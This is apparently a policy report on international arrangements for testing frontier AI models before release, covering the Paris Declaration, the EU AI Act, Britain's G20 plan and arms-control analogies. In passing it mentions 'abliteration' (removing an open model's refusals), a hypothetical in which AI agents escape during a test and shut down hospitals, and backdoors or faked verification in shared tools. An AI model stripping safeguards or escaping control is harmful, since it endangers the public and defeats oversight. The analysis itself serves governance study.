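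### A possible UN institution

The signatories also want UN members to "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026).

The comparison to the IAEA makes the proposal look stronger than it is. The IAEA sends inspectors to check nuclear material under agreements that states have signed, and both nuclear superpowers belonged to the agency from its beginning in 1957. The September call doesn't mention inspectors, and Hindustan Times (2026) noted that it leaves the thresholds undefined. "Enable verification" could mean sending testers into a company or only publishing a common method.

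Governments could discuss the idea at the UN's global dialogue on AI. Its first session, held in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, was open to all 193 member states, and the second will be in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. But the dialogue has no power to require anyone to submit a model. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them. The General Assembly could set up an agency over their objections, but the agency would have no authority over companies in either country. Even China, which wants the UN to lead on AI, has not signed the call.

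Critics who share the signatories' worries think this route is too slow. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, welcomed the call but wrote that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions" (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*). Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he thinks society is losing control of the companies rather than the technology, and he wants governments to enforce existing European law and the laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

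It is unclear why Britain and France did not sign. They may have preferred their own initiatives. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced his plan for the G20 at the UN the day after the call, and French President Emmanuel Macron held his own meeting in November. Britain was also about to lobby Washington to restore AISI's early access to American models, and may have thought a public demand for mandatory testing would not help. It is less likely that the two countries opposed independent testing, since both belong to the Network and France soon signed a declaration that cites the September call with approval.

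### The Paris Declaration of November 9, 2026

About 50 people joined Macron's meeting, many by video, including heads of government, researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI. The meeting produced a joint declaration, which France calls the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Governments and companies signed the same text, whereas at Seoul companies had signed a separate one.

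The table shows what each side agreed to do, according to the full text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

| Subject | Governments | Developers of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Help build a common framework for evaluating models | Help build the framework; support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
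| Publication | Publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format | Same, and disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks |
| Warning | Share information and provide protected channels for whistleblowers | Share information |
| Shutdown | No specific undertaking | Install mechanisms to shut down models within their control |
| Liability | Recognise that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage | No specific undertaking |

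The testing clause is weaker than the demand made in September because it omits the words "mandatory" and "pre-deployment". Developers promise to support independent evaluation only where appropriate and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets AISI test some of its models, or one that allows testing only after release, could sign without changing anything.

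Elsewhere the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. The force of this tougher-sounding commitment depends on the country, because companies would have nothing to comply with where no such standards exist.

The shutdown clause is the declaration's strongest. It isn't qualified by "where appropriate", and it covers models during training and internal use, which most testing arrangements don't. It applies only to models within the developer's control, so it doesn't cover copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. Developers also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", altering an open model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but they don't promise a remedy. The declaration doesn't assign anyone to check that a shutdown mechanism works.

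The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential" and recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious hacking and loss-of-control incidents. They set no deadline for reporting and name no office to receive the reports. They agree only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. The United States and China had at least announced a dedicated channel in September, though it still lacked a threshold and a contact.

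The declaration could still be useful to the Network. The signatories recognise that it can make test methods and results easier to compare, and they want a public repository for non-sensitive findings, perhaps including stress-test results and procedures for attacking a model's safeguards. A country without its own testers could learn a good deal from it. The most sensitive findings, such as those on weapons, would presumably stay out of the repository.

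### Who signed in Paris

Governments published different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Dutch government's list, published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. These are the nine countries whose leaders took part in the meeting, according to a French communiqué summarised in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone may have signed late, or the Dutch may have listed participants as signatories.

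The texts differ slightly in wording. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text list verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian text does not.

If Britain did sign, it has changed its position since February 2025, when it and the United States refused to sign the declaration of an earlier Paris summit. DW reported that China supported that declaration, but China is on neither list from 2026.

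US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the November meeting but did not sign. The EU was not on the list of participants, according to *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX. The omission was strange because France, Finland and the Netherlands are bound by EU rules on the models under discussion.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, along with Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face and several smaller firms. Google and Meta did not, as the Canadian technology site BetaKit pointed out. Amazon, xAI and all the Chinese developers are also missing from both lists.

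A company's signature is a poor guide to whether it shares frontier models for testing. Google did not sign, but it had given AISI its Gemini 4 Argon model for testing only weeks earlier. Some signatories, such as the video company Synthesia, don't build frontier models. The absence of Meta and xAI is more worrying because neither has been a regular partner of AISI's.

The signatories set no penalties for breaking the declaration. The French communiqué didn't include a timetable either, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Libnanews also reported that Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. A common framework can allow some variation, but a developer facing nine approaches will probably follow the one it prefers.

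### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to companies that place models on the European market, wherever they are based. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, took effect on August 2, 2025. Makers must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

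Makers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, even if the models are open-source. The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that the leading models exceed. The maker must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also run its own tests on the model, including attacks on the model's safeguards, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

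The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises the makers and can investigate in stages:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. If these are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or if officials need to investigate a systemic risk, the office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.
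3. The Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw or recall it from the market.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a company solely for refusing access to a model. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments known as the digital omnibus, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as recruitment, but it did not propose postponing the fines for general-purpose models.

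These powers are much stronger than anything AISI or CAISI has, but they are weak before release. The law's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. The AI Office may learn early about a large model through the notification duty, but it has no clear power to demand tests before launch. An EU official with a justified suspicion about an unreleased model would need the company's consent to test it, as a British official would.

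The voluntary code of practice partly fills this gap. Companies that sign it agree to report to the AI Office and to have qualified outsiders evaluate most models with systemic risk. But the evaluators don't have to be government institutes, and Meta refused to sign the code when it came out in 2025.

There is no public record of the AI Office obtaining a frontier model before its release. The short-lived offer of Mythos in June 2026 came from negotiation rather than the Act. In September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which is separate from the AI Office, also gained access to Mythos 5 through negotiation. The Commission's power to impose fines was a few weeks old by then and may have encouraged Anthropic to agree, but the talks had begun long before.

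Spielkamp's demand for enforcement is therefore reasonable for models on sale in Europe. Enforcement would do little about the break-ins that worried the September signatories, several of which happened while companies were still testing their models. The Act also can't do much about models with open weights, because an order to withdraw a model would not remove copies that Europeans had already downloaded.

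### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Unlike the September call and the Paris Declaration, a G20 agreement would include the United States and China, because both are members and the group works by consensus.

Burnham told the UN in September that he would seek "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. His model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups agreed on principles that each country then put into practice, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). The precedent is encouraging in that the United States and China both took part. But every member in 2008 already had regulators with legal power over its banks, and few have anything similar for frontier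 models.

On November 30 Burnham gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact, after the city that will host the leaders on November 27 and 28, 2027. He wants agreement on four points:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the wrong hands

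The third would matter most for shared testing, though checking a company's risk management may not be the same as testing its model before release. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, AISI will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

Burnham based his case on a letter from AISI. The institute wrote that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this. It also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until the Manchester summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

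Yet the British government will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). One argument for this order is that a strict British law might lead companies to launch elsewhere first. But it also means Burnham is asking other leaders to support independent checks that his own institute has no legal power to carry out.

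Washington is the main obstacle. The White House opposes global governance of AI, as EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026) reported in October, and Trump took the same position at the APEC summit in November. But his administration does cooperate in other ways. Burnham announced a British-American AI partnership on critical infrastructure in the same UN speech, and Bessent joined the Paris meeting. Trump might accept a short list of technical standards that each country applies in its own way, but he would almost certainly reject a treaty or a UN inspectorate.

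Britain has also talked of a "coalition of the willing", which suggests that it is preparing for a partial agreement. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), citing Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as difficulties for the plan. If the coalition went ahead without the United States and China, it would have much the same weakness as the September call.

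### Market access, expertise and goodwill

The best argument for going ahead without the leading countries is that they want customers. At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, days after Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, Macron said that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries or companies access to advanced American models, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

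Macron expected progress within weeks, and the controls ended two weeks later. European pressure may have helped, but probably not much. The published reasons for ending the controls were Anthropic's concessions to Washington, and foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5. Europe has less bargaining power than the size of its market suggests, because its businesses rely on American cloud computing, chips and AI models. If a company delayed a launch in Europe to avoid a test, it would lose sales, but European hospitals and banks would go without its tools for finding software flaws.

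The United States could use its market in the same way, probably to greater effect. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body under US government oversight. It would test frontier models for dangerous abilities for up to 30 days before release. Testing would be voluntary at first, but later a model from any country would have to pass to enter the American market. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded favourably, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models.

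Under Hassabis's plan, citizens of other countries would benefit from tests they didn't pay for, but American officials would still oversee the testers and could decide what to share. The plan doesn't explain how the body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. A developer that publishes its weights and earns little in the United States could ignore the body.

States can also offer expertise. Britain "can't compete with China or the US" in computing power or number of developers, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), but companies value AISI because it finds weaknesses they have missed. Its offer to help other countries could spread some of that benefit to states that could never afford such an institute. King Charles's prestige also helps. Executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon came to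 Buckingham Palace on December 4 to launch AI principles, which include shared responsibility for foreseeable harms but aren't meant to shape regulation.

Britain's expertise has brought it more early access than the EU has gained through its market and its law. But AISI still lost some of that access in September, and Britain's arrangements depend on companies' consent, whereas the EU's powers do not once a model is on sale. Expertise therefore seems to work better with companies before release, and law after it. Neither has given another state a reliable way to examine an unreleased model when Washington objects.

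The United States has not yet seriously objected to the EU's powers. If the AI Office demanded access to a newly launched American model and the Commerce Department required an export licence for that access, the EU could fine the developer for refusing, and the United States could penalise it for complying without a licence. The developer could avoid both penalties by withdrawing the model from Europe, which would protect Europeans from its direct use but not from an attacker using it elsewhere.

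## Why states stay in, hold back or leave

Governments rarely quit shared testing outright. The United States has never left the Network, but since 2025 it has missed a joint exercise, stopped publishing most of its test results and kept Britain waiting for some models. A simple decision rule helps explain this partial participation. Research on international organisations and the records of three older security agreements give some idea of how well the rule fits what states do.

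### A decision rule

A state takes part in an arrangement when

learning + harm avoided + trust > secrets + delay + freedom

- **Learning** is what its testers find out about foreign models and methods that they couldn't find out alone.
- **Harm avoided** is the damage at home that cooperation prevents, such as an attack that a partner's warning helps to stop.
- **Trust** is the goodwill and credibility the state earns, which it can use in other negotiations.
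- **Secrets** are what partners, or spies inside a partner's systems, could learn about its models and their weaknesses.
- **Delay** is the time its companies and users lose while foreigners run their tests.
- **Freedom** is the choices it gives up, such as releasing a model despite a partner's warning.

Each term measures only the difference that taking part makes. If OpenAI fixes a weakness that AISI found, users in Brazil are safer whether or not Brazil helped with the test, so the fix gives Brazil no reason to join.

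The table applies the rule to an ambitious proposal, in which each state lets the others' institutes test its companies' models before release. The scores run from 0 to 10 and are only illustrative.

| | Leader | Close rival | State without frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Harm avoided | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Trust | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Secrets | −6 | −5 | −1 |
| Delay | −3 | −3 | −1 |
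| Freedom | −3 | −4 | −2 |
| Total | −5 | +1 | +7 |

The leader refuses, the rival accepts by a narrow margin, and the state without developers accepts easily because it has few secrets to lose. But if the leader stays out, the rival can no longer learn about the leader's models. The rival's learning score might fall from 7 to 2, which would bring its total to −4, so it would refuse too. The remaining states could still form a group, but they would have few frontier models to test.

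The leader may accept a smaller proposal, such as joint tests limited to a model that is already public. Its losses might fall to 1 for secrets, 0 for delay and 1 for freedom. Its gains would also fall, perhaps to 1 for learning, 1 for harm avoided and 2 for trust, but the total would be +2.

If AI agents escaped during a test and shut down hospitals in all three countries, each government would see more harm to avoid, and its score for that would rise by 6. The incident might also convince the leader and the rival that their models are valuable weapons, which would raise each one's score for the damage from exposing secrets by 3.

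| Total score for the ambitious proposal | Leader | Close rival | State without frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | −5 | +1 | +7 |
| After it, if only fear of harm rises | +1 | +7 | +13 |
| After it, if fear of exposure rises too | −2 | +4 | +13 |

The same accident can therefore bring the leader in or keep it out. The rival's +4 in the last row also depends on the leader taking part. If the leader refuses and the rival's learning falls to 2 again, the rival's total drops to −1.

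Someone using a rule like this can justify any decision in hindsight by picking scores that fit. The rule is more useful for predicting whether a change should move a state towards staying in, holding back or leaving. It also treats each government as a single actor, although a government's testing institute and cyber defence office may value secrets very differently.

### Why the leader gains least from access in return

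After his September 2026 summit with Xi, President Trump gave a leading state's reason for holding back. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News. He said the United States was ahead of China by at least a year or a year and a half, and that some people say two. He also said that "they" wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead.

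China would learn more from shared testing than the United States would. Chinese testers with early access to an American model would see abilities that Chinese companies' models might not have for months, while American testers would mostly see abilities they already knew. American testers can also download most leading Chinese models after release, so a reciprocal agreement would give them little more than an earlier look.

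The argument is weaker if the lead is small or shrinking. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, found that some open-weight models were catching up with frontier models in hacking tests, though the best closed models kept an advantage in the hardest work. A state that expects to lose its lead has a reason to negotiate early, while its rival still has a lot to gain from access and might offer something valuable in return.

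Trump's reasoning also leaves out the damage that an accident with a Chinese model could do to American hospitals, however far ahead American companies are. A warning from Beijing would therefore be useful. Trump agreed to an incident channel at the same summit, which fits the rule because a warning exposes few secrets.

The argument can't explain why Washington kept Britain waiting, since Britain has no frontier developer that could catch up.

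### Demanding agreements and large memberships

Agreements that require more of their members are harder to enforce. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines an agreement's "depth" as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom were replying to what they called the managerial school, scholars who had found that states usually keep their agreements without any threat of punishment. These scholars blamed most breaches on vague texts, a lack of capacity or changing circumstances.

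Downs and colleagues objected that states mostly choose easy agreements. They compared this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsal time but still plays few wrong notes because it has switched to easier music.

Their model has two states that would each charge 100 percent tariffs without an agreement. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each can gain more for a while by cheating. The agreement survives only if

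gain from cheating ≤ loss per period of punishment × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

Here T is the number of periods the punishment lasts, and δ is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one. With their δ of 0.95, the sum in brackets is about 1.85 for two periods of punishment and 19 for permanent punishment. As tariff cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their example, two periods of punishment are enough to protect a 5 percent cut, but even permanent punishment can't protect a cut of more than about 37 percent.

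By this reasoning, good compliance with the Network's guidance would prove little, because members don't have to do much to follow it. An agreement on access to unreleased models would require much more of them, and America's allies have no good way to punish a breach. If Britain stopped testing American models in protest, it would lose information and the companies would lose free advice, but the White House would hardly be affected.

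In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett published work on a related question, how many states will join an environmental agreement. In a simple version of his argument, each state that contributes gives up 10, and its contribution is worth 4 to every state, including itself. Two contributors would each receive only 8, so it takes at least three, who each receive 12. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop contributing, so none of them has a reason to leave. In a group of four, however, a member that leaves keeps 10 and loses only 4, because the other three will carry on. The group therefore settles at three members, however many states there are.

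If each contribution is worth only 1.5 to every state, the group settles at seven. This is larger than the group that forms when each contribution is worth 4, even though the states have less to gain from cooperating. Full cooperation among twenty states would be worth 20 to each state at a value of 1.5 (20 × 1.5 − 10), compared with 70 at a value of 4 (20 × 4 − 10).

Shared testing fits this model only in part. States that contribute nothing still benefit when a company fixes its safeguards, as they would from cleaner air. But members of a testing group can withhold their findings from others, which gives other states a reason to join. Participation has shrunk as the demands have grown. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, the Network has ten members, and only two governments have published joint tests of an unreleased model.

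### Research on withdrawal

States seldom leave formal international organisations. They did so 387 times between 1914 and 2022, or three to four times a year across all countries and organisations, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*

The two political scientists had published a statistical study of the subject in 2019, covering 493 organisations and about 200 withdrawals since 1945. Each observation was one country's membership of one organisation in one year, and they used a method designed for rare events. They tested three groups of possible causes: domestic politics, the features of the organisation, and geopolitics.

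Geopolitics mattered most. Countries were more likely to leave if their preferences had moved away from those of other members, or if other states had left before them. The level of democracy in the country and in the organisation came next. Nationalism was not a key factor, contrary to what many commentators had assumed after Brexit and Trump's first election. However, the political scientist Seung-Whan Choi concluded in 2022 that nationalism was important.

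In their 2026 paper, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas again found no systematic link between leaving organisations and nationalism or populism, noting that many nationalist governments never leave any. They changed their emphasis on contagion and now say it is not the norm. When exits come in clusters, the usual cause is geopolitical turmoil or one country leaving several organisations at once. They also found that countries with declining power are more likely to leave because they expect to bargain from a weaker position later, while rising powers have a reason to wait.

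On this view, leaving is often a last attempt to get better terms. States carry out only about 10 percent of their threats to withdraw. In 2018, for example, Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs and dropped the threat. About half of the countries that do leave eventually return.

A state that leaves can also lose some trust. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) argues that other governments and market analysts may see a withdrawal as a broken commitment. The organisation usually survives, but its risk of collapse increases if a founding member leaves, and the United States was the Network's founding chair.

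Applying this research to AI requires some caution. It covers only treaty-based organisations with a secretariat, so an exit from the Network would not appear in its data. The 2019 study also left out lesser retreats, such as when a state stops attending meetings or working on projects, which matter most in shared testing.

Still, some of the parallels are close. In January 2026 Trump announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, yet the United States was still in the Network when it met in July. NIST had said that one reason CAISI took part was to counter authoritarian influence. The United States had a similar motive for returning to UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 2023, when it feared that China would gain influence there in its absence. It is due to leave again on December 31, 2026. Members may have changed the Network's name to accommodate a dissatisfied partner, but there is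 no public record of the United States threatening to leave.

### Missile launch notices under the Hague Code

Under the 2002 Hague Code of Conduct, member states file annual declarations about their ballistic missile programmes and give notice before they launch a missile or space rocket, so that other states don't mistake a test for an attack. Like shared AI testing, the code is non-binding and depends on a few states that hold most of the dangerous technology.

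Membership grew from 93 states in 2002 to 128 by early 2008 and 145 by August 2026. The two most important members gave no notices for part of that period.

| Year | Launch notices under the Code | UN votes in favour of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Russia begins | 161 |
| 2008 | Russia stops on January 1; the United States has never begun | 159 |
| 2010 | The United States begins in June | 162 |
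| 2022 | Exchange continues during the war in Ukraine | 167 |

Members keep their submission rates secret, so the total number of notices each year is unknown (Brockmann and Héau, *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation*). The UN votes measure general approval of the code, which barely changed when Russia stopped sending notices. The missile specialist Dennis Gormley complained in 2009 that the two states with the largest missile forces had both failed to keep their promises.

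Russia privately said it stopped because other members had rejected its proposal to make the duties more optional and because some of them weren't sending notices themselves, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Halts Missile Launch Notices*. The second complaint fits the decision rule only in part. Russia was sending notices to every member of the Code and getting none from the United States through it, but it already learned about American long-range missile launches under a separate agreement between the two countries. The United States had been waiting for a planned joint centre for sharing early-warning data with Russia in real time. It began sending notices in 2010 to encourage Russia to resume.

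The annual declarations are a better example for the managerial school. Only about a third of members filed one in 2005. Once states with nothing to declare could use a simplified form, the share rose to more than two thirds within a few years, according to *The HCoC at Twenty* (Maitre and Meyzonnade, 2022). Most of the states that had not been filing had no missiles and no secrets to protect, so they needed less paperwork, and punishing them would have been pointless.

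That bilateral agreement has worked much better than the Code. Since 1988, Moscow and Washington have each told the other before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Russia kept doing so after February 2023, when it suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear forces, and it notified Washington before firing a new missile at Ukraine in 2024. The joint centre, a far more intrusive project, never opened. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) conclude from such cases in *Mitigating Miscalculation* that modest, clearly defined agreements between two states tend to last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail. Downs and colleagues' theory would predict much the same.

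China has stayed outside the Code. It notified several countries of a missile test over the Pacific in 2024 and did so again in July 2026, though the State Department complained that the second notice came only hours ahead and gave too little detail. In August the United States and forty other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice. The Chinese ambassador dismissed the statement as "political" and said that China's voluntary notices created no obligation, according to nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026).

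Alberque and colleagues suggest several reasons for China's reluctance. Regular notices of tests could help American intelligence observe them and draw attention to their number. Chinese officials also worry that if encounters become safer, the United States will take more risks near China's coast.

The Pentagon believes China has also used military contacts as a reward or punishment. China cut off defence talks in August 2022 and resumed senior contacts only after the two presidents met in November 2023. If Beijing treats the new AI incident channel the same way, it may stop using it during a crisis, when the channel would be most useful.

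### Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

Each year, members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to declare their high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. They agreed on the system in 1986. It became more important after the 2001 protocol failed, because the convention still has no routine inspections.

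Participation is poor but improving. According to CBW Events (2025), which reports on the convention's meetings, the number of declarations has risen in most years over the past decade, with a small peak in 2016 and a dip in 2017.

| Year | Members that filed a declaration |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 106 |
| 2024 | 113 |
| 2025, by September 12 | 108 |

The last figure, from the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), is 57 percent of the 189 members. The deadline had been April 15. The unit expected 2025 to set a record. It had only four staff positions.

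Secrecy is unlikely to explain most of the missing declarations, since a country without a biological defence programme has little to hide. CBW Events suggests that some states may not see what the declarations achieve. These states have little to gain or lose by declaring, and one with a small foreign ministry may never get round to it. An online system introduced in 2024 may have helped, although the number of declarations submitted was already rising.

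States can submit more declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) without anyone learning more about the most dangerous work, and the same is true of AI companies' answers to the Hiroshima Process questionnaire. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists doubts about whether the declarations are complete and accurate, a lack of analysis, and restricted access to many of them.

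### How the Open Skies Treaty lost its two largest members

The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, lets members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph military sites. The host country gets 72 hours' notice, and any member can buy copies of the pictures. These flights are much closer to testing a partner's unreleased model than sending a form is.

| Date | Event | Members afterwards |
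|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A dispute between Russia and Georgia halts regular flights for the year | 34 |
| November 22, 2020 | The United States leaves | 33 |
| December 18, 2021 | Russia leaves | 32 |

The first Trump administration accused Russia of breaking the treaty by restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Some American officials also thought Russia's flights were collecting information on American infrastructure. As in the worked example, the state with the best technology had the least to gain. The United States has excellent spy satellites and learned relatively little from the flights, while many of its European allies had no such satellites and wanted the treaty to continue.

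Russia's exit shows that one departure can cause another. After the United States withdrew, Russia could no longer fly over American territory, but America's allies could still fly over Russia. Russia was therefore learning less while remaining no less exposed. It asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass their pictures to the United States, and left when it did not get the assurances it wanted. It may be unusual across all organisations for one departure to lead to another, but it is easy to understand where the benefits depend on one particular member.

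The United States stayed out after a change of president. In May 2021, the Biden administration told Russia that it would not rejoin, citing Russian violations.

### Five explanations for the AI record

States' actions on AI since 2023 have several competing explanations. The table lists the explanation that best fits each major episode and the main reason to doubt it.

| Episode | Best explanation | Reason for doubt |
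|---|---|---|
| Every US administration keeps unreleased models from China, 2023–2026 | Technological lead | Distrust would lead to the same policy |
| The United States misses the agent exercise, July 2025 | Change of government | A reorganisation may have left it short of staff |
| Export controls and first review, from June 2026 | Fear of leaks and misuse | Officials may also have wanted an advantage for American users |
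| American review stays short and voluntary, June 2026 | Domestic industry | The administration dislikes regulation anyway |
| The United States and China agree on an incident channel, September 2026 | Alarm after incidents | Both leaders wanted results from their summit |

America's technological lead can't explain changes in its policy towards allies, because it was already ahead in 2023 and 2024, when it helped found the Network and tested models alongside Britain. The lead better explains why the United States has consistently refused to give China access, though even there it is hard to separate from distrust. The Biden administration discussed AI risks with China in Geneva without offering it models to test, and David Sacks's objection that nobody could verify Chinese promises would apply whichever country was ahead.

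A change of government fits the events of early 2025 best. Within weeks of Trump's return, the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and by June it was reorganising its testing institute. But the administration renegotiated its agreements with companies instead of cancelling them, and AISI kept its access to American models. The most severe restrictions came 17 months into Trump's term, so the election alone can't explain them. In Britain, by comparison, a Conservative government founded AISI, which has continued under two Labour prime ministers with a new name but much the same work.

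By June 2026, the models had become better at hacking. Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April, and the executive order and the export controls followed within about ten weeks. RUSI describes this as "securitisation", which means treating an issue as such an urgent threat that a small circle of officials can decide it outside normal politics. The timing supports this explanation, but fear of leaks is only one form of securitisation. The official reason for keeping models from Britain in September was to secure American systems first. That head start would make sense even if British security were perfect, so national advantage may have mattered too.

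Alarm after incidents appears to have encouraged cooperation in some cases and discouraged it in others, as in the worked example. The break-ins of summer 2026 preceded the US-China incident channel, the request to keep new models from Britain, and 22 leaders' call for mandatory testing. Most of those leaders' countries have no frontier developer and little to lose from testing. The order of events supports a link in each case but doesn't prove one. The United States and China had already held talks on AI risks in 2024 without a comparable incident beforehand, and the September summit also extended a trade truce.

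Industry pressure is a better explanation for the content of the American order than for its effect on allies. After Sacks reportedly raised concerns about the stricter draft, the maximum time the government could have with a model fell from 90 days to 30. Companies are unlikely to have controlled foreign access too, because the export controls took Anthropic's best products off the market. RUSI notes that companies have one commercial reason to favour American agencies, since giving early access may give a developer an advantage in bidding for government contracts.

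The reversal of October 2026 is the hardest episode to explain, because Washington gave no public reason and three possible causes would each have led to the same result. American agencies may have finished testing the September models, so that the security reason no longer applied. British lobbying may have persuaded American officials that the quarrel was damaging an ally's trust in them, or the companies may have wanted their British tester back.

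Restrictions can also give the states they exclude less reason to take part in shared testing. After the June cut-off, RUSI expected more governments to invest in their own models or rely on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. It pointed to a group of British companies planning a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and to regional projects in Latin America and Southeast Asia. Most of these will probably not match the leading American models. But a government that depends less on American models has less to learn from testing them, and if Britain gained a frontier developer, it would have its own secrets to protect.

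## Ways for rivals to test without giving away secrets

A state that won't show a rival its unreleased models may still accept testing that reveals less. The table lists five options, starting with the one that reveals least.

| Option | What goes in | What comes out | What could leak | Who could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common test standards | Knowledge that both sides already have | A shared document | Very little | A state that steers the standard to suit its own companies |
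| Exchange of methods | Testing techniques and software | Better tests on both sides | Ways to get more out of a model | A state that takes good methods and offers only poor ones |
| Parallel tests of an open-weight model | Agreed tasks, staff and computing power | Comparable scores | How skilled each side's testers are | A state that reports a false score, though the other can repeat the test |
| Exchange of summary results | Scores from tests that each side ran on its own models | Early warning of what the rival's models can do | How far ahead or behind a state is | The state that ran the test, because nobody else can repeat it |
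| Tests of a rival's unreleased model in a secured facility | A model from one side and a test from the other | A result that both may trust | The model or the test | The developer, the tester or whoever built the equipment |

### The 2025 study of cooperation between rivals

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judged four areas of work by four risks:

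1. The work could advance the most powerful AI in general, including its harmful abilities.
2. It could help the rival more than it helps one's own side.
3. It could reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure.
4. It could give the rival an opportunity to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They concluded that two of the areas were less challenging for rivals than the others.

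| Area | Judgement | Main reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Research on verification (ways to check claims about AI systems) | Less challenging | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security; a rival could build in a way to fake compliance |
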